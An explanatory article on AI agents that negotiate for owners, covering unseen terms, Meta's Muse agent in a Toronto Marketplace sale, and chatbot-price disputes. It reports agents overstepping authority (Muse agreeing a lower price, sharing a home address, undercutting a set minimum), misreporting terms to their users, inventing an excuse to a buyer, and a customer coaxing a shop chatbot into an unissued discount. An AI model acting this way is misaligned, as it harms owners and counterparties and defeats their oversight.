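# When an AI agent agrees a price its owner has not seen

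## How a bargain is delegated, and who sees the terms first

In delegated bargaining, a representative negotiates for someone else, as when an estate agent haggles over a house for its seller or a purchasing manager haggles with suppliers for a supermarket. People and businesses now give some of this work to software built on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Such software is an agent when it can send or accept offers on someone's behalf. Its owner (lawyers say "principal") is the person or business that it bargains for and that bears the result. The counterparty is the person, business or second agent on the other side.

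The idea of delegating a bargain to software is about thirty years old. In 1996 Chavez and Maes had a prototype marketplace called Kasbah, whose software negotiated within price limits and deadlines that users set. Users could also require their final approval of a deal. Owners today still use both preset limits and final approval as safeguards. AI Engineer's *Agentic Commerce*, an online explanatory chapter, adds that the Kasbah experiment used play money and that people still handed over the goods themselves. An agent built on a language model can also write free text, so it can put a delivery date, a free lamp or a home address in the same message as a price, and the counterparty may read that message hours before the owner does.

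### How the agent commits its owner

Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, point out that a language model by itself only takes in text, called the prompt, and puts out more text. It needs other software to act on the world, which Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, sorts into planning, memory and tools. A tool is an outside program that the model can call, for instance to query a search engine or make a payment.

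Owners state their wishes in the prompt. A firm with a bargaining agent configures the agent and hands the bargaining over to it, so *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of bargaining in supply chains, treats the prompt as the contract between firm and agent. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment on honesty in haggling, the prompt names the item, a persona for the agent to adopt and the price at which the agent could always trade elsewhere. The model replies with one to three sentences of strategy, which the other side never sees, followed by a message and an action.

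Whether a commitment is clear depends on how the agent is built. In some systems, the agent commits by calling a tool. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) gave their agents one tool for making an offer, another for accepting or rejecting one, and a third for ordinary messages, so that every offer and acceptance was logged unambiguously. In an ordinary chat window there is only the message, and "I could do 155" might be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a remark about the market. Bergemann and colleagues built separate tools because they could not otherwise tell these apart, which was a measurement problem for them. The ambiguity is worse for an owner, because the counterparty reads the message first and decides what it meant.

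### Prices, ranges and limits

A reservation price is the worst price at which a party still prefers a deal to no deal: the least a seller would take, or the most a buyer would pay. Call the seller's *s* and the buyer's *b*. If *b* is at least as high as *s*, the prices from *s* to *b* form the bargaining range, and any price in it leaves both sides no worse off than walking away. If *b* is lower than *s* there is no range, and the sensible result is no deal. For a price *p* inside the range, Bergemann and colleagues measure how well each side did by its share of the gain:

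- seller's share = (*p* − *s*) / (*b* − *s*)
- buyer's share = (*b* − *p*) / (*b* − *s*)

In an invented example, a seller lists a desk at $200 but would accept $150, and a buyer would pay up to $190. Any price between $150 and $190 is acceptable to both, so there is $40 to divide. The seller's agent agrees to $155 and promises delivery on Friday. The seller gets $5 of the $40, or 12.5 per cent, and the buyer gets the other 87.5 per cent.

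A price floor is the lowest price an owner allows a selling agent to agree to, and a price ceiling is the highest price an owner allows a buying agent to agree to. Both are instructions, whereas a reservation price is a fact about what the owner prefers and exists whether or not she writes it down. The seller of the desk might set her floor at $160 to leave herself some margin, set it at $150, or forget to set one.

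A reservation price also depends on the other terms of the deal. The seller's $150 minimum may apply only if the buyer collects the desk. If Friday delivery means hiring a van for $25, the $155 deal leaves her with $130, and she would have done better to keep the desk. The deal would still pass a check on price alone, because $155 is above her minimum.

### Four moments in one sale

The times in this version of the desk sale are again illustrative. The seller writes her instructions at 9:00 and goes to work. At 14:10 the agent offers the desk at $155, with delivery on Friday, and at 14:20 the buyer accepts. The seller opens the app at 21:00.

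| Moment | What the owner knows | What the agent's records contain | What the counterparty knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction, 9:00 | Her reservation price, her diary, and what she typed | What she typed | The listing at $200, and his own limit of $190 |
| Offer, 14:10 | Nothing new | $155, delivery Friday | $155, delivery Friday |
| Acceptance, 14:20 | Nothing new | A closed deal | A closed deal, with the messages saved |
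| Owner's first sight, 21:00 | The terms, if the agent's summary is right or she reads the chat | The same as at 14:20 | The same as at 14:20, after nearly seven hours to act on it |

From 14:10 to 21:00 the sale has *unseen terms*, which are terms that the counterparty has received from the agent but the owner has not yet read. This period starts with the agent's offer, because from then on the buyer alone decides whether there is a deal. If the buyer had proposed $155 and the agent had accepted, the period would have started at 14:20. An owner who asks to approve only what her agent accepts would therefore still not see the agent's own offers before they go out.

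In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) varied whether the user saw the terms before the agent committed to them. The experiment covered seven bargaining games, eight models and 11,200 runs. In some runs, the agent worked alone from a written description of its user's preferences, and its acceptance ended the game. In others, another language model played the user, who could talk privately with the agent and had to consent before a deal closed.

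The simulated user never saw the messages between the two agents, only its own agent's reports, so it could be wrong about the terms. One agent told its user that the counterparty was offering $52 when the offer was $48. A language model acting as judge found that agents made misreports of this kind, falsely claimed to have done something, or invented urgency towards the user in 14.3 per cent of games.

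The law of agency partly addresses this problem for human representatives. Kolt cites the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential American summary of the law, under which an agent must make a reasonable effort to give the principal the facts that the principal would want to have. Kolt writes that it is unclear how to apply this duty to software, because there is no settled way to determine what an AI agent "knows" or whether it reports it accurately. The duty also does not address the fact that the counterparty learns the terms first. If a seller's human broker agrees a price in the afternoon and telephones the seller at 21:00, the broker may have been diligent, but the buyer has still known the terms for hours longer than the seller.

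### A broken limit, a disappointing price, or no limit

A seller who grumbles about the $155 might have any of three complaints, and they call for different repairs.

If her prompt set a floor of $160, the agent broke a stated limit. She is still better off than with no sale if the buyer collects, because her reservation price was $150. Riedl and Desai give a parallel from human agency. An owner tells an agent to send a document overnight for no more than $100, and the agent spends $150. If that exceeds the agent's authority, the agent owes the owner the extra $50. Legal penalties of this kind do not apply to a software agent, so someone else has to pay the difference.

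Suppose instead that the floor was $150. The agent then obeyed its instructions, but she would have held out for $175. Similarly, the agent in the mailing example finds one courier at $95 and another at $75, and chooses the $95 one. Riedl and Desai think this choice is probably reasonable and authorised, given doubts about the cheaper service, but the owner may still dislike it. Bergemann and colleagues score the two failures separately. An agent must at least respect the reservation price, and its share of the gain measures its skill beyond that minimum. The owner's prompt does not settle that share. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* set models from three companies against one another and found that the choice of model for each side can shift who gets the money. Google's Gemini did consistently well, while Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, as seller, tended to fall back on passive counter-offers of cost plus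 a margin.

The prompt may also have named no floor, as in "Sell my desk, listed at $200." A sale at $155 would then breach no instruction, and neither would one at $120. Kolt argues that instructions to agents are almost inevitably incomplete, and that the law has long handled this by requiring a human agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants. A friend selling the desk would probably call the owner before accepting $120. Riedl and Desai discuss a shopping bot that failed to make this kind of inference when it paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. An owner usually wants to buy at the best available price, but when eggs are scarce it might be better to go without.

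In some arrangements, the agent may accept certain deals on its own but must ask its owner about others. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 openly downloadable models with instructions of this kind. The instructions set a value good enough for the agent to accept alone and a reservation value it must never go below. Between the two, it had to ask first. An agent that closes a deal in that range without asking has respected the reservation value but exceeded its permission. In 30 per cent of the situations, the simulated owner also tightened the limit partway through. Of the agreements that followed, 13 per cent met only the old limit, so whether they kept to the owner's stated limit depends on which version is applied.

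### A different secret from the usual one

Every haggle involves hidden information. The buyer of the desk does not know that the seller would take $150, and the seller does not know that the buyer would pay $190. Designers of bargaining agents try to keep such limits secret. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, the buying agent's prompt states its reservation price and instructs it never to accept anything higher or reveal the figure in a message. Liu measured the value of this secrecy with a simple rule-based agent, which captured on average 70 per cent of the gain that a faithful agent could have won. When Liu added one sentence stating the agent's limit, it captured nothing. The counterparty was a script that fully exploits any such disclosure, which Liu concedes is harsher than the language models an agent would meet today.

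Unseen terms differ from a secret reservation price because they are hidden from the owner herself. The seller keeps her $150 reservation price secret because secrecy helps her, but she gains nothing from not knowing about the agreed $155, except the time she saved by not being there. The two problems also need different remedies. *Used Car Salesbots?* removes the secrecy around reservation prices by adding a line to the prompt that tells an agent the other side's. With that line, the seller's agent might hold out for $185, but the seller would still not know that she has to deliver a desk on Friday.

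An agent can also agree a price and reveal its owner's limit in the same message. In Liu's tests, agents told the counterparty the owner's limit in between 2 and 80 per cent of episodes, depending on the model. When this happens in a chat the owner has not opened, the buyer knows both the price agreed on her behalf and how much lower she would have accepted.

### What unseen terms cost

The most obvious drawback is a worse price, since an owner who sees $155 before it goes out can say no. Pan and colleagues found payouts 13.7 per cent higher on average for parties with an interactive user, though for one of the eight models, Claude Sonnet 5, the average gain was small and not statistically significant. The consent step does not explain the whole gain. When the user answered only with stock phrases such as "I'll leave it to you", the gain vanished (−0.3 per cent), and when the user took a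 real part in the opening consultation but was passive afterwards, it was 7.0 per cent. Owners seem to get better prices by telling their agents things. The users in the study were simulated, and whether human owners would behave like them is a guess.

Promises about things other than price are harder to limit because the owner may not have thought of them. In one of Pan and colleagues' games, an agent offered to cut its hourly rate in exchange for guaranteed follow-on work, which was not among the terms under negotiation. AI Engineer distinguishes permission to answer a question about a product from permission to grant a discount or promise delivery. The same chapter mentions an assistant that had no access to the calendar and offered a customer a date that was already booked. The desk seller's agent may have the same problem with Friday. Promises can also bring people to the owner's home.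 Sataua's *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man’s house* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse agent gave a buyer a seller's home address and arranged a pickup without the seller's knowledge.

The buyer has a written record of the agreement, and before the seller reads it, between 14:20 and 21:00, he may have turned down another desk, sold his old one or arranged to be at home on Friday. The longer the terms stay unseen, the more he may have done in reliance on them. The seller can no longer return to where she stood at 9:00; she can perform the deal, ask to change it, or break what the buyer takes to be a promise. Whether the law would hold her to it depends on what she had allowed the agent to do and what she had led the buyer reasonably to believe it could do. Even if she is legally free to back out, doing so could hurt her reputation, because the buyer can post a review.

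### Why owners delegate anyway

Delegation frees the owner to do something else. Kolt stresses that this benefit comes with exposure to risk, because an owner has limited ways to control an agent without defeating the purpose of having one. A seller who reads every message before the agent sends it avoids some typing but still has to spend time on the negotiation.

An agent can also reply while its owner is busy. If a buyer writes at 14:05, when the seller is in a meeting, the seller's agent can answer at 14:10, when the buyer might otherwise have moved on to the next listing. Software can also prolong a negotiation without taking up anyone's evening, which is worth money. Backus and colleagues studied more than 25 million eBay negotiations and, according to Bergemann and colleagues, found that more patient buyers get lower prices.

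The same eBay research found that people bargain differently over cheap and expensive items because haggling has a fixed cost. That cost matters most when deals are small and numerous. The bargaining range on the desk is $40, so half an hour of messages can use up most of the possible gain. A dealer with a thousand such desks would spend about 167 hours bargaining at ten minutes each, and an agent makes that bargaining worthwhile. But if the agent's prompt sets no minimum price and it gives away $20 more than it needed to on each desk, the dealer is $20,000 worse off and may not find out until a thousand buyers have their terms in writing.

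## Meta's Muse agent and the keyboard sale in Toronto

Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, was the seller whose home address Muse gave to a buyer. Meta launched Muse, its personal agent, on 8 September 2026. In its launch statement, Meta (2026) promised that the agent could negotiate for people and keep working after they closed the app, and gave selling a car for more money as an example. Robb wanted to find out whether Muse could spare him some haggling on Facebook Marketplace, Meta's service for selling second-hand goods locally. "I kind of went into it like a guinea pig," he told the Associated Press, whose report the Los Angeles Times published as *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard*.

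In late September he handed Muse his listings for a day, including a Logitech MX Keys Mini keyboard listed at C$15.

### The evening of the pickup

NDTV Profit's *Facebook Marketplace Mishap* describes screenshots of the chat that Robb posted. The seller's messages, none of which Robb had written, gave a buyer named Usman the pickup location for the keyboard. Usman replied that he would try to come that night and would write before leaving. He later settled on a time between 20:00 and 22:00.

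Muse had also agreed a price below C$15, reportedly C$10, which Robb called "a lowball price". It is unclear who suggested the lower figure. Robb told the Associated Press that Muse accepted the buyer's offer. Narváez wrote in *Muse, IA de Meta, reveló la dirección de un usuario*, for the news agency Europa Press, that Muse cut the price on its own initiative. A rule that Muse must ask before accepting an offer would have stopped the sale only in Robb's version.

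| Time | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before the sale | Robb enters his address as the pickup point and lets Muse reply automatically | Robb's account, after going through the logs with Meta |
| Hour unknown | Muse agrees a lower price and sends Usman the address | Robb's posts and his screenshots of the chat |
| Hour unknown | Usman says he will come between 20:00 and 22:00 | Screenshot of the chat |
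| About 21:15 | Usman arrives and starts sending messages | Muse's report to Robb, in a screenshot |
| 21:27 | An automatic reply tells Usman "Yep I'm here!" | The same report |
| 21:38 | Usman leaves, angry, and gives Robb a negative rating | The same report |
| Later that evening | Muse sends Usman an apology from Robb's account | The same report |
| Late that night | Muse tells Robb | Robb's posts and the screenshot |

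Robb learned of all this, from the price to the apology, late that night. Muse's message to him began, "Bad news on the MX Keys Mini pickup" (Business Today, *Meta Muse AI allegedly shared user’s address*). Robb later said that Muse had not asked him about the sale until the buyer had shown up (Constantin, 2026, *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*).

The sources do not give the time of the agreement, but the terms went unseen by Robb for at least 53 minutes. Usman had driven for half an hour, according to TechRadar's *‘You gotta never do that again’*, so he must have had the address by about 20:45, and Muse's message to Robb described Usman's departure at 21:38. The gap was probably nearer two hours or more. Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Cypriot newspaper article that draws on the Guardian's reporting, puts the apology about an hour after Usman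 gave up. Smartmania's *Chtěl prodat klávesnici, místo toho měl cizince u vchodu*, from a Czech technology site, adds that Muse wrote to Usman first and to Robb only afterwards.

Muse's apology made things slightly worse for Robb. According to Politis, Muse told Usman that Robb had got caught up in something, which it had made up. Muse's report to Robb also mentioned an offer to try again another day. If Muse made that offer to Usman, it had given him a second set of terms that Robb had not seen, while trying to repair the damage from the first.

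### What "always allow" allowed

Robb at first said he had approved neither the deal nor the sharing of his address. After going through the logs with Meta's team, he added that Muse had requested permission during set-up to message people interested in his listings, Smartmania reports. He could allow this once or always, and he chose "Allow Always". That let Muse keep sending messages in his name from a prepared template, which contained the pickup address he had typed in himself.

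This is a standing permission, which means consent given once that covers all later actions of a kind, in this case sending Marketplace messages. But Robb clicked the second option believing that Muse would still send him purchase offers for approval, according to VTC News' *Trợ lý AI của Meta tiết lộ địa chỉ nhà*, a Vietnamese report based on the Guardian's. He also told the Associated Press that he had expected Muse to check with him before it shared the address.

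His expectation was reasonable if messages are seen as talk before a deal, but in a pickup sale the seller does almost everything by message until the buyer is at the door. "It's still available" and "come at eight" go through the same chat window as "I can do ten", which may be a commitment. Anyone allowed to send any message can therefore agree to any price, and there was no later step at which Muse had to stop.

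An owner who is buying has better protection. Meta says that Muse checks with the person before sensitive actions, such as sending an email or making a purchase. A buying agent therefore has to pause at the checkout, where the owner can see the price before any money moves. A seller who takes cash at the door has no checkout. Robb's only safeguard was the permission request for messages, and he had already given permanent approval. Bergemann and colleagues gave their agents one tool for offers and another for ordinary messages. With the same separation, a permission request on the offer tool would have come up at the moment Robb had in mind.

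Owners can narrow a Muse permission to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Most of these limits would not have helped Robb. If he had limited Muse to Marketplace, the keyboard and that one day, it could still have agreed a price of C$10 with Usman, because the whole exchange fell within those limits. A limit by task might have worked, but only if the permission screen separated answering questions from accepting offers, and according to published accounts, the screen Robb saw did not.

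Muse also runs alongside a second agent called Sentinel, which must approve anything Muse does that reaches the internet and asks the owner for permission when needed. According to an explanation quoted by SiliconANGLE, Muse cannot override Sentinel. This check is useful when an agent exceeds its permissions, but much less so when the owner has given broader permission than he realises, because messages to a buyer then count as permitted. What Sentinel did with the messages to Usman is unknown.

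Meta lets owners give standing permissions because, its executives told Axios, people who have to approve every small action may start approving by reflex, which can undermine safety. Meta therefore designed Muse to ask about more sensitive actions and to go ahead with lower-risk tasks that the owner has already authorised. This argument is strong for a sale this small, because if Robb had had to approve each reply about a C$15 keyboard, he might as well have typed the replies himself. But the price is a poor measure of the risk. If the C$10 figure is right, the discount cost him only C$5, but the same messages also led a stranger to come to his building at night.

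### Misreading or design

Early commentators assumed that Muse had exceeded a narrow permission. In *Meta’s Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller’s home*, published on the blog of the security company Malwarebytes, Arntz (2026) warned that an agent allowed to send automatic replies may act as if it were also allowed to give out private details or arrange meetings for its owner. Mint's *Meta Muse AI shares user's address on marketplace* similarly distinguished permission for a task from approval of each action within it, and suggested that Muse had treated the pickup as part of the task.

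Muse's explanation fits this view. Politis reports that when Robb questioned Muse later, it replied that he had entered the address as a pickup point and had separately approved automatic replies, and that it had wrongly taken the two together as permission to send the address to buyers. This is weak evidence, because a language model asked to explain an earlier action writes a plausible explanation, which may not describe what caused the action.

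The log review suggests a simpler cause, at least for the address. If the approved template already contained it, Muse did not need to infer anything and simply sent text that the standing permission covered. On this account, the fault lay mainly in the permission request, which did not make clear to Robb what he was approving, and a more careful model with the same template would have sent the same address.

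The lower price is harder to explain than the address, which a template can include. To agree to it, Muse had to accept an offer or make one, and Smartmania's account of the review does not cover how that happened. The published accounts also do not give a minimum price for the keyboard. If Robb did not set one, Muse broke no price limit by agreeing to C$10, and his complaint is that it should have asked him.

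### A minimum price missed by $100

Robb had set a minimum price for another of his listings, and Muse "seemingly suggested he would accept a price $100 below" that minimum, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. Meta acknowledged the agent's error when the AP asked about it, but did not comment further.

The report doesn't identify the item or its price, or make clear whether anyone bought it. It is also unclear from the word "suggested" whether Muse made an offer that the buyer could have accepted immediately. But Robb had stated a limit, and Meta accepted that its agent got this wrong. In the keyboard case, by contrast, the two sides disagreed for days about what Robb had permitted.

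An invented example shows how much an error of this size can cost. Suppose the item was a bicycle, that Robb's minimum of $400 was also his reservation price, and that the buyer would have paid up to $450. The bargaining range is then $50 wide. If the bicycle sells for $300, the seller's share of the gain is

(300 − 400) / (450 − 400) = −2,

or minus 200 per cent. Robb would be $100 worse off than if he had kept the bicycle. The buyer's share would be 300 per cent: he would take the whole $50 gain and another $100 out of Robb's pocket.

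The message does harm even if no sale follows. Agents in Liu's tests sometimes revealed their owner's real limit, but Muse apparently stated a limit lower than the real one. A buyer who would have paid $420 for the bicycle now has reason to hold out for $300. If Robb returns to the chat and insists on $400, he will seem to have gone back on his word.

Muse probably sent this message under the same standing permission, since Robb had granted it for Marketplace as a whole. If so, nobody read the figure before the buyer did. The permission did not cause the error, but approving each message would have given Robb a chance to notice that the price was $100 too low before the buyer saw it. It is also unclear from the published accounts how Muse stored the minimum. If the minimum was only a sentence in Robb's instructions, the model had to apply it in every reply, whereas software outside the model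 could have checked the figure against it before the message was sent.

### Instructions after the fact

After Robb learned of the failed pickup, he tried to narrow Muse's permission. "Don't agree for pickup unless you check with me," he wrote, without mentioning prices. According to NDTV Profit, Muse answered that it would not confirm any specific pickup without his clear approval, and it recommended changing the automatic replies so that they no longer claimed he was at home.

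Robb later told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test whether it would comply. According to Politis, Muse gave the address to five more people. The claim comes from Robb via the Guardian and deserves some caution, because neither the Associated Press report nor Smartmania's account of the log review includes it, and Meta is not reported to have confirmed it. The template could explain it, though. If the automatic replies kept using a text that contained the address, an instruction in Robb's private chat with Muse might have changed nothing until someone also edited the template or withdrew the permission. Robb eventually disconnected Muse from most of his apps, which was close to withdrawing the permission.

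### Meta's answer

David Singleton, a vice president of engineering at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, replied publicly within about a day. He had contacted Robb to investigate. He wrote that Meta had consistently found, in similar past reports, that Muse was "following direct instructions and correctly asked for permission", as Constantin quotes him. Robb denied that this was true in his case.

After the review, Singleton said Muse had not breached Meta's privacy controls. According to VTC News, he also said Meta valued the chance to learn from the experience and would keep improving the product. Robb said the company promised to explain the scope of the permission more clearly.

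Both men were partly right. Muse had asked for permission once, during set-up, and Robb had given it, but he had never approved a sale to Usman at a particular price. Meta's finding concerns whether Muse stayed within its settings. An agent can do that and still agree a price its owner would have refused, so the finding doesn't settle whether an agent should have to ask again before accepting an offer. Meta's promise of clearer wording suggests that it saw some fault in how it had asked for permission. The public knows about the logs only from these statements by Robb and Meta. The exact text of the permission screen would help to show how natural Robb's misunderstanding was.

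Meta also says that Muse shows people a complete audit trail of what it has done and plans to do, and that it comes back to them "when something changes or when it needs approval". If the trail worked as Meta describes, Robb could have opened it that afternoon or evening and found the pickup. An owner who checks the trail would see the terms sooner, but Robb had delegated the haggling so that he would not have to check. A notification when Usman agreed to come would have helped him more, but by his account the first one came after Usman had left.

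### The buyer who thought he was talking to Robb

Usman did not know that software was answering him, and Smartmania notes that he could not reliably tell this from the chat. Politis reports that he set out with his wife and daughter, sent a photograph of the building's entrance when he arrived, and finally asked the man he took to be Robb why he had troubled him if he did not want to sell. Robb had assumed that Meta, which runs Marketplace, Messenger and Muse, would make it clear when its agent was writing.

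This affected how much Usman relied on what he read. A person who writes "Yep I'm here!" normally knows where he is, but Muse could not verify that Robb was at home, as it later acknowledged in a message to him. Usman had waited 12 minutes when the "Yep I'm here!" reply came, and he stayed for another 11. With the drive there and presumably the same drive back, the trip took him nearly an hour and a half, for a discount of perhaps C$5.

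Robb proposed that Meta label automatic replies "Sent By Muse". The label might have prompted Usman to ask to hear from the owner himself before getting into the car. It would not have told him whether Robb had seen the price, because Muse can send terms the owner has approved as well as terms he has never read. For a buyer about to travel, knowing whether the owner has seen the price is more useful than knowing that Muse sent the message.

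Robb himself wrote to Usman the next day to explain what had happened. Usman is not reported to have held him to the agreed price, so the case did not test whether such a deal binds the seller. The two men cleared up the misunderstanding, and Usman later bought something else from Robb.

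## Chatbots that promised a price, and when the business is bound

Unlike the buyer of Robb's keyboard, the customers in three other disputes wanted the business to honour what its chatbot had told them. A Toronto car dealer gave in after a broadcaster called, a small British shop refused, and Air Canada lost before a tribunal in British Columbia. Only the Air Canada case produced a ruling, and that chatbot had misdescribed a refund policy rather than agreed a price. Much of the law on such promises therefore has to come from older rules about human agents and simpler machines.

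### BMW Toronto and the $27,162.79 offer

Zack Giacomelli bought a used 2021 BMW X3 from BMW Toronto in 2023. In 2026 the car needed expensive repairs, and he asked whether the dealership would buy it back. According to *BMW Dealer Forced to Pay $5,000 Extra for Used X3* (Edelstein, 2026), which draws on a CBC News report, someone called Quinn then texted him, asked about the car and offered C$27,162.79, exactly what he still owed on his loan.

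Giacomelli was pleased, and asked for a little more to see what would happen. His counteroffer was $28,500 according to Jalopnik's *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, and $28,000 according to The Autopian's *BMW Dealership Honors Terrible Deal Made By Its AI Chatbot*. Quinn replied that the figure sounded reasonable and that "the team" would consider it, then suggested he come in to "lock in today at 3:30". Moments later a salesperson phoned to withdraw the offer. He said that Quinn was a chatbot and had made a mistake, and that the dealership would pay $20,000 at most.

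The dealership reinstated the first figure after CBC News contacted it in June. Carscoops' *He Thought He Beat A BMW Salesman On Price* reports that Giacomelli accepted immediately and that Quinn had never identified itself as AI. The dealer paid $7,162.79, or about 36 per cent, more than it had meant to.

Sales manager Scott Shadbolt told CBC News that an employee had communicated badly and that Quinn had treated the payoff amount, the sum that would clear Giacomelli's loan, as the price the dealership was willing to pay. He added that Quinn was never programmed to negotiate and should only have passed on offers from staff. His account explains the first figure, which matched the loan to the cent. It doesn't explain as well why Quinn called the higher counteroffer reasonable, since a program that only passes on offers would not assess them.

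A price ceiling would have caught the mistake only if someone had already valued the car and entered a figure near $20,000. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It’s okay to stub your toe* (2026) argues instead that a person should approve any binding purchase offer, while a chatbot can answer routine questions or book an appointment with little oversight. BMW Toronto has reached the same conclusion, and only employees will present buy-back offers from now on. BMW Toronto's staff noticed the error far sooner than Robb learned of his keyboard sale, but Giacomelli already had the price in writing.

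### A discount code that the shop never issued

The evidence for the second dispute is thinner. It comes from a post of 6 February 2026 on Reddit's r/LegalAdviceUK forum, in which the owner of a small British business asked for help. dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant* quotes the post, and Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* bases a legal argument on it. Neither includes the customer's version or the full chat.

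The chatbot answered questions and registered orders from 6 p.m. to 9 a.m., when the owner was away. It had worked well for more than six months. Then, by the owner's account, a customer spent an hour with it. The customer got it to show its arithmetic, moved the conversation to percentage discounts on a theoretical order, and pretended to be impressed. The chatbot made up a code for 25 per cent off and later raised the discount to 80 per cent.

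The shop's checkout rejected the code. The customer placed an order for more than £8,000 anyway, paid a deposit and wrote the code in the comments. If £8,000 was the price before the discount, he expected to pay £1,600 and the shop stood to lose £6,400. The owner wrote to cancel the order, the customer threatened to sue, and the owner refunded his money.

Giacomelli had used no tricks. Jalopnik contrasts his case with that of the Chevrolet dealer whose chatbot agreed to sell a Tahoe for $1, an absurd price that the buyer had engineered. The British customer falls between the two, since he worked to get his discount, but it was one that shops sometimes offer in clearance sales.

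### Moffatt v. Air Canada

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The airline's chatbot answered that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced bereavement rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in that answer linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel.

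Moffatt bought two one-way tickets, for $794.98 and $845.38, and applied for the reduction well within the 90 days. Air Canada refused it. A representative admitted by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed to the linked page.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided the case in February 2024. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, Rivers (2024) treated it as a claim of negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that doing so caused a loss.

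Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He read it as treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jalopnik quotes an account that attributes those words to the airline, but they are Rivers's paraphrase. Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the website, and that Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate. The airline also relied on terms in its tariff, but never gave the tribunal a copy.

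Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the cost of two bereavement fares of $380 plus taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02. An arithmetic error seems to have left Moffatt $10 short, because the two tickets add up to $1,640.36 and Rivers used $1,630.36.

Edelstein describes this as a case in which the airline had to honour a fare rebate, but Rivers did not enforce a contract. Damages for misrepresentation aim to put the customer where they would have been without the false statement, while damages for breach of contract aim to put them where they would have been if the business had kept its promise. The two measures gave Moffatt about the same amount, because Rivers took the bereavement fare as the market value of the flights. They can differ widely when a chatbot has agreed to sell something for a fraction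 of its price.

The ruling carries little formal weight. The tribunal hears small claims of up to $5,000, according to Mondaq's *It Was My Chatbot Not Me*, and its ruling is not a court decision, as Business Law Today points out. The record was also limited, since Moffatt had no lawyer, an employee represented the airline, and Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. Rivers therefore had no occasion to consider whether a language model, which composes its answers, differs from a program with a fixed set of replies. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental development of law that had previously dealt with pre-programmed tools.

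Lawyers elsewhere still treat the decision as the leading example. The Legal 500's *Deploying Chatbots, Don’t Overlook The Legal Risks* (2026) says the decision does not bind courts in England and Wales but reflects how they would probably approach a similar dispute. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha, in *AI chatbots and corporate liability*, think South African courts might well reason the same way, though no reported case there has tested the point. This reliance on a small-claims decision suggests that no higher court has yet ruled on a chatbot's promise of a price.

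### Whether there was an offer

A customer who wants to enforce a price in contract first has to show that one side offered it and the other accepted. An offer is a statement that a reasonable listener would take to mean that the speaker will be bound once the listener accepts. A price in a shop window or on a website is usually only an invitation to deal, which asks other people to make offers. In online shopping, the customer's order is therefore normally the offer, and the shop accepts by confirming or dispatching it. Business Companion, a guide for traders in Great Britain, explains that people can make a contract verbally, in writing or by conduct, for instance by paying at a self-service checkout.

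On this view, the British customer's order was an offer to buy at 80 per cent off, and the owner rejected it by cancelling. The earlier chat helps the customer less than it might seem, because discussing a theoretical order hardly shows a readiness to be bound. The deposit weakens the shop's case, because taking it could count as accepting the order. Even then, the two sides would have to argue over whether the order was at the full or the discounted price.

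A provision of the Virginia Code (2000) on contracts for software and other computer information covers a situation close to that of the code in the comments box. It excludes from the contract any term that a person adds while having reason to know that the electronic agent cannot react to it. A customer whose code has just failed at the checkout has good reason to suspect that the same software will not read his comments. The provision does not apply to a British sale of goods, but a British court could reach the same result by asking what the customer could reasonably have believed.

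Quinn's first message looks much more like an offer. It named an exact price for a particular car and was addressed to the one person who could sell it. But Giacomelli countered with a higher figure, and under the ordinary rule, someone who makes a counteroffer rejects the original offer and can no longer accept it. Jalopnik writes that he thought he could still fall back on the $27,162.79, but strictly he could do so only if the dealership renewed the offer. Quinn's reply that the team would consider the higher figure did not accept that figure either.

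A lawyer consulted by CBC News was more sympathetic to Giacomelli, saying it was reasonable for him to think he had an agreement because Quinn had arranged a meeting to "lock it in". A court would then have had to decide whether the agreed price was $27,162.79 or the higher amount. The dealership had a respectable defence, and it seems to have paid because of the publicity.

A business can generally withdraw an offer until the other side accepts it, so an owner who reads her agent's offer before then can still take it back. In the desk sale, the seller had ten minutes to do this, from 14:10 to 14:20, and was at work at the time.

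### Actual and apparent authority

If there was an offer, the next question is whether the agent had authority to make it for the business. Actual authority covers what the owner has allowed the agent to do, expressly or by implication. A seller whose prompt sets a minimum price of $160 has given the agent no actual authority to sell at $155.

Apparent authority protects a buyer who has not seen the prompt. It depends on what the owner's conduct leads the buyer reasonably to believe, so a private limit in the prompt does not reduce it. Because the belief must come from the owner's conduct, an agent cannot create authority simply by claiming to have it, for example by writing "I am authorised to give you 80 per cent off".

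Hinojosa argues that a business does enough to be bound by a chatbot's promises when it puts the chatbot on its own site, under its own brand, in an official customer-service role. The business also chose the software and can monitor it, while a customer cannot tell an authorised promise from an unauthorised one. If businesses could disown such promises, she writes, they could use automation to avoid liability. She argues that liability will push companies towards clearer limits and human review, in answer to the objection that it will deter them from trying new tools.

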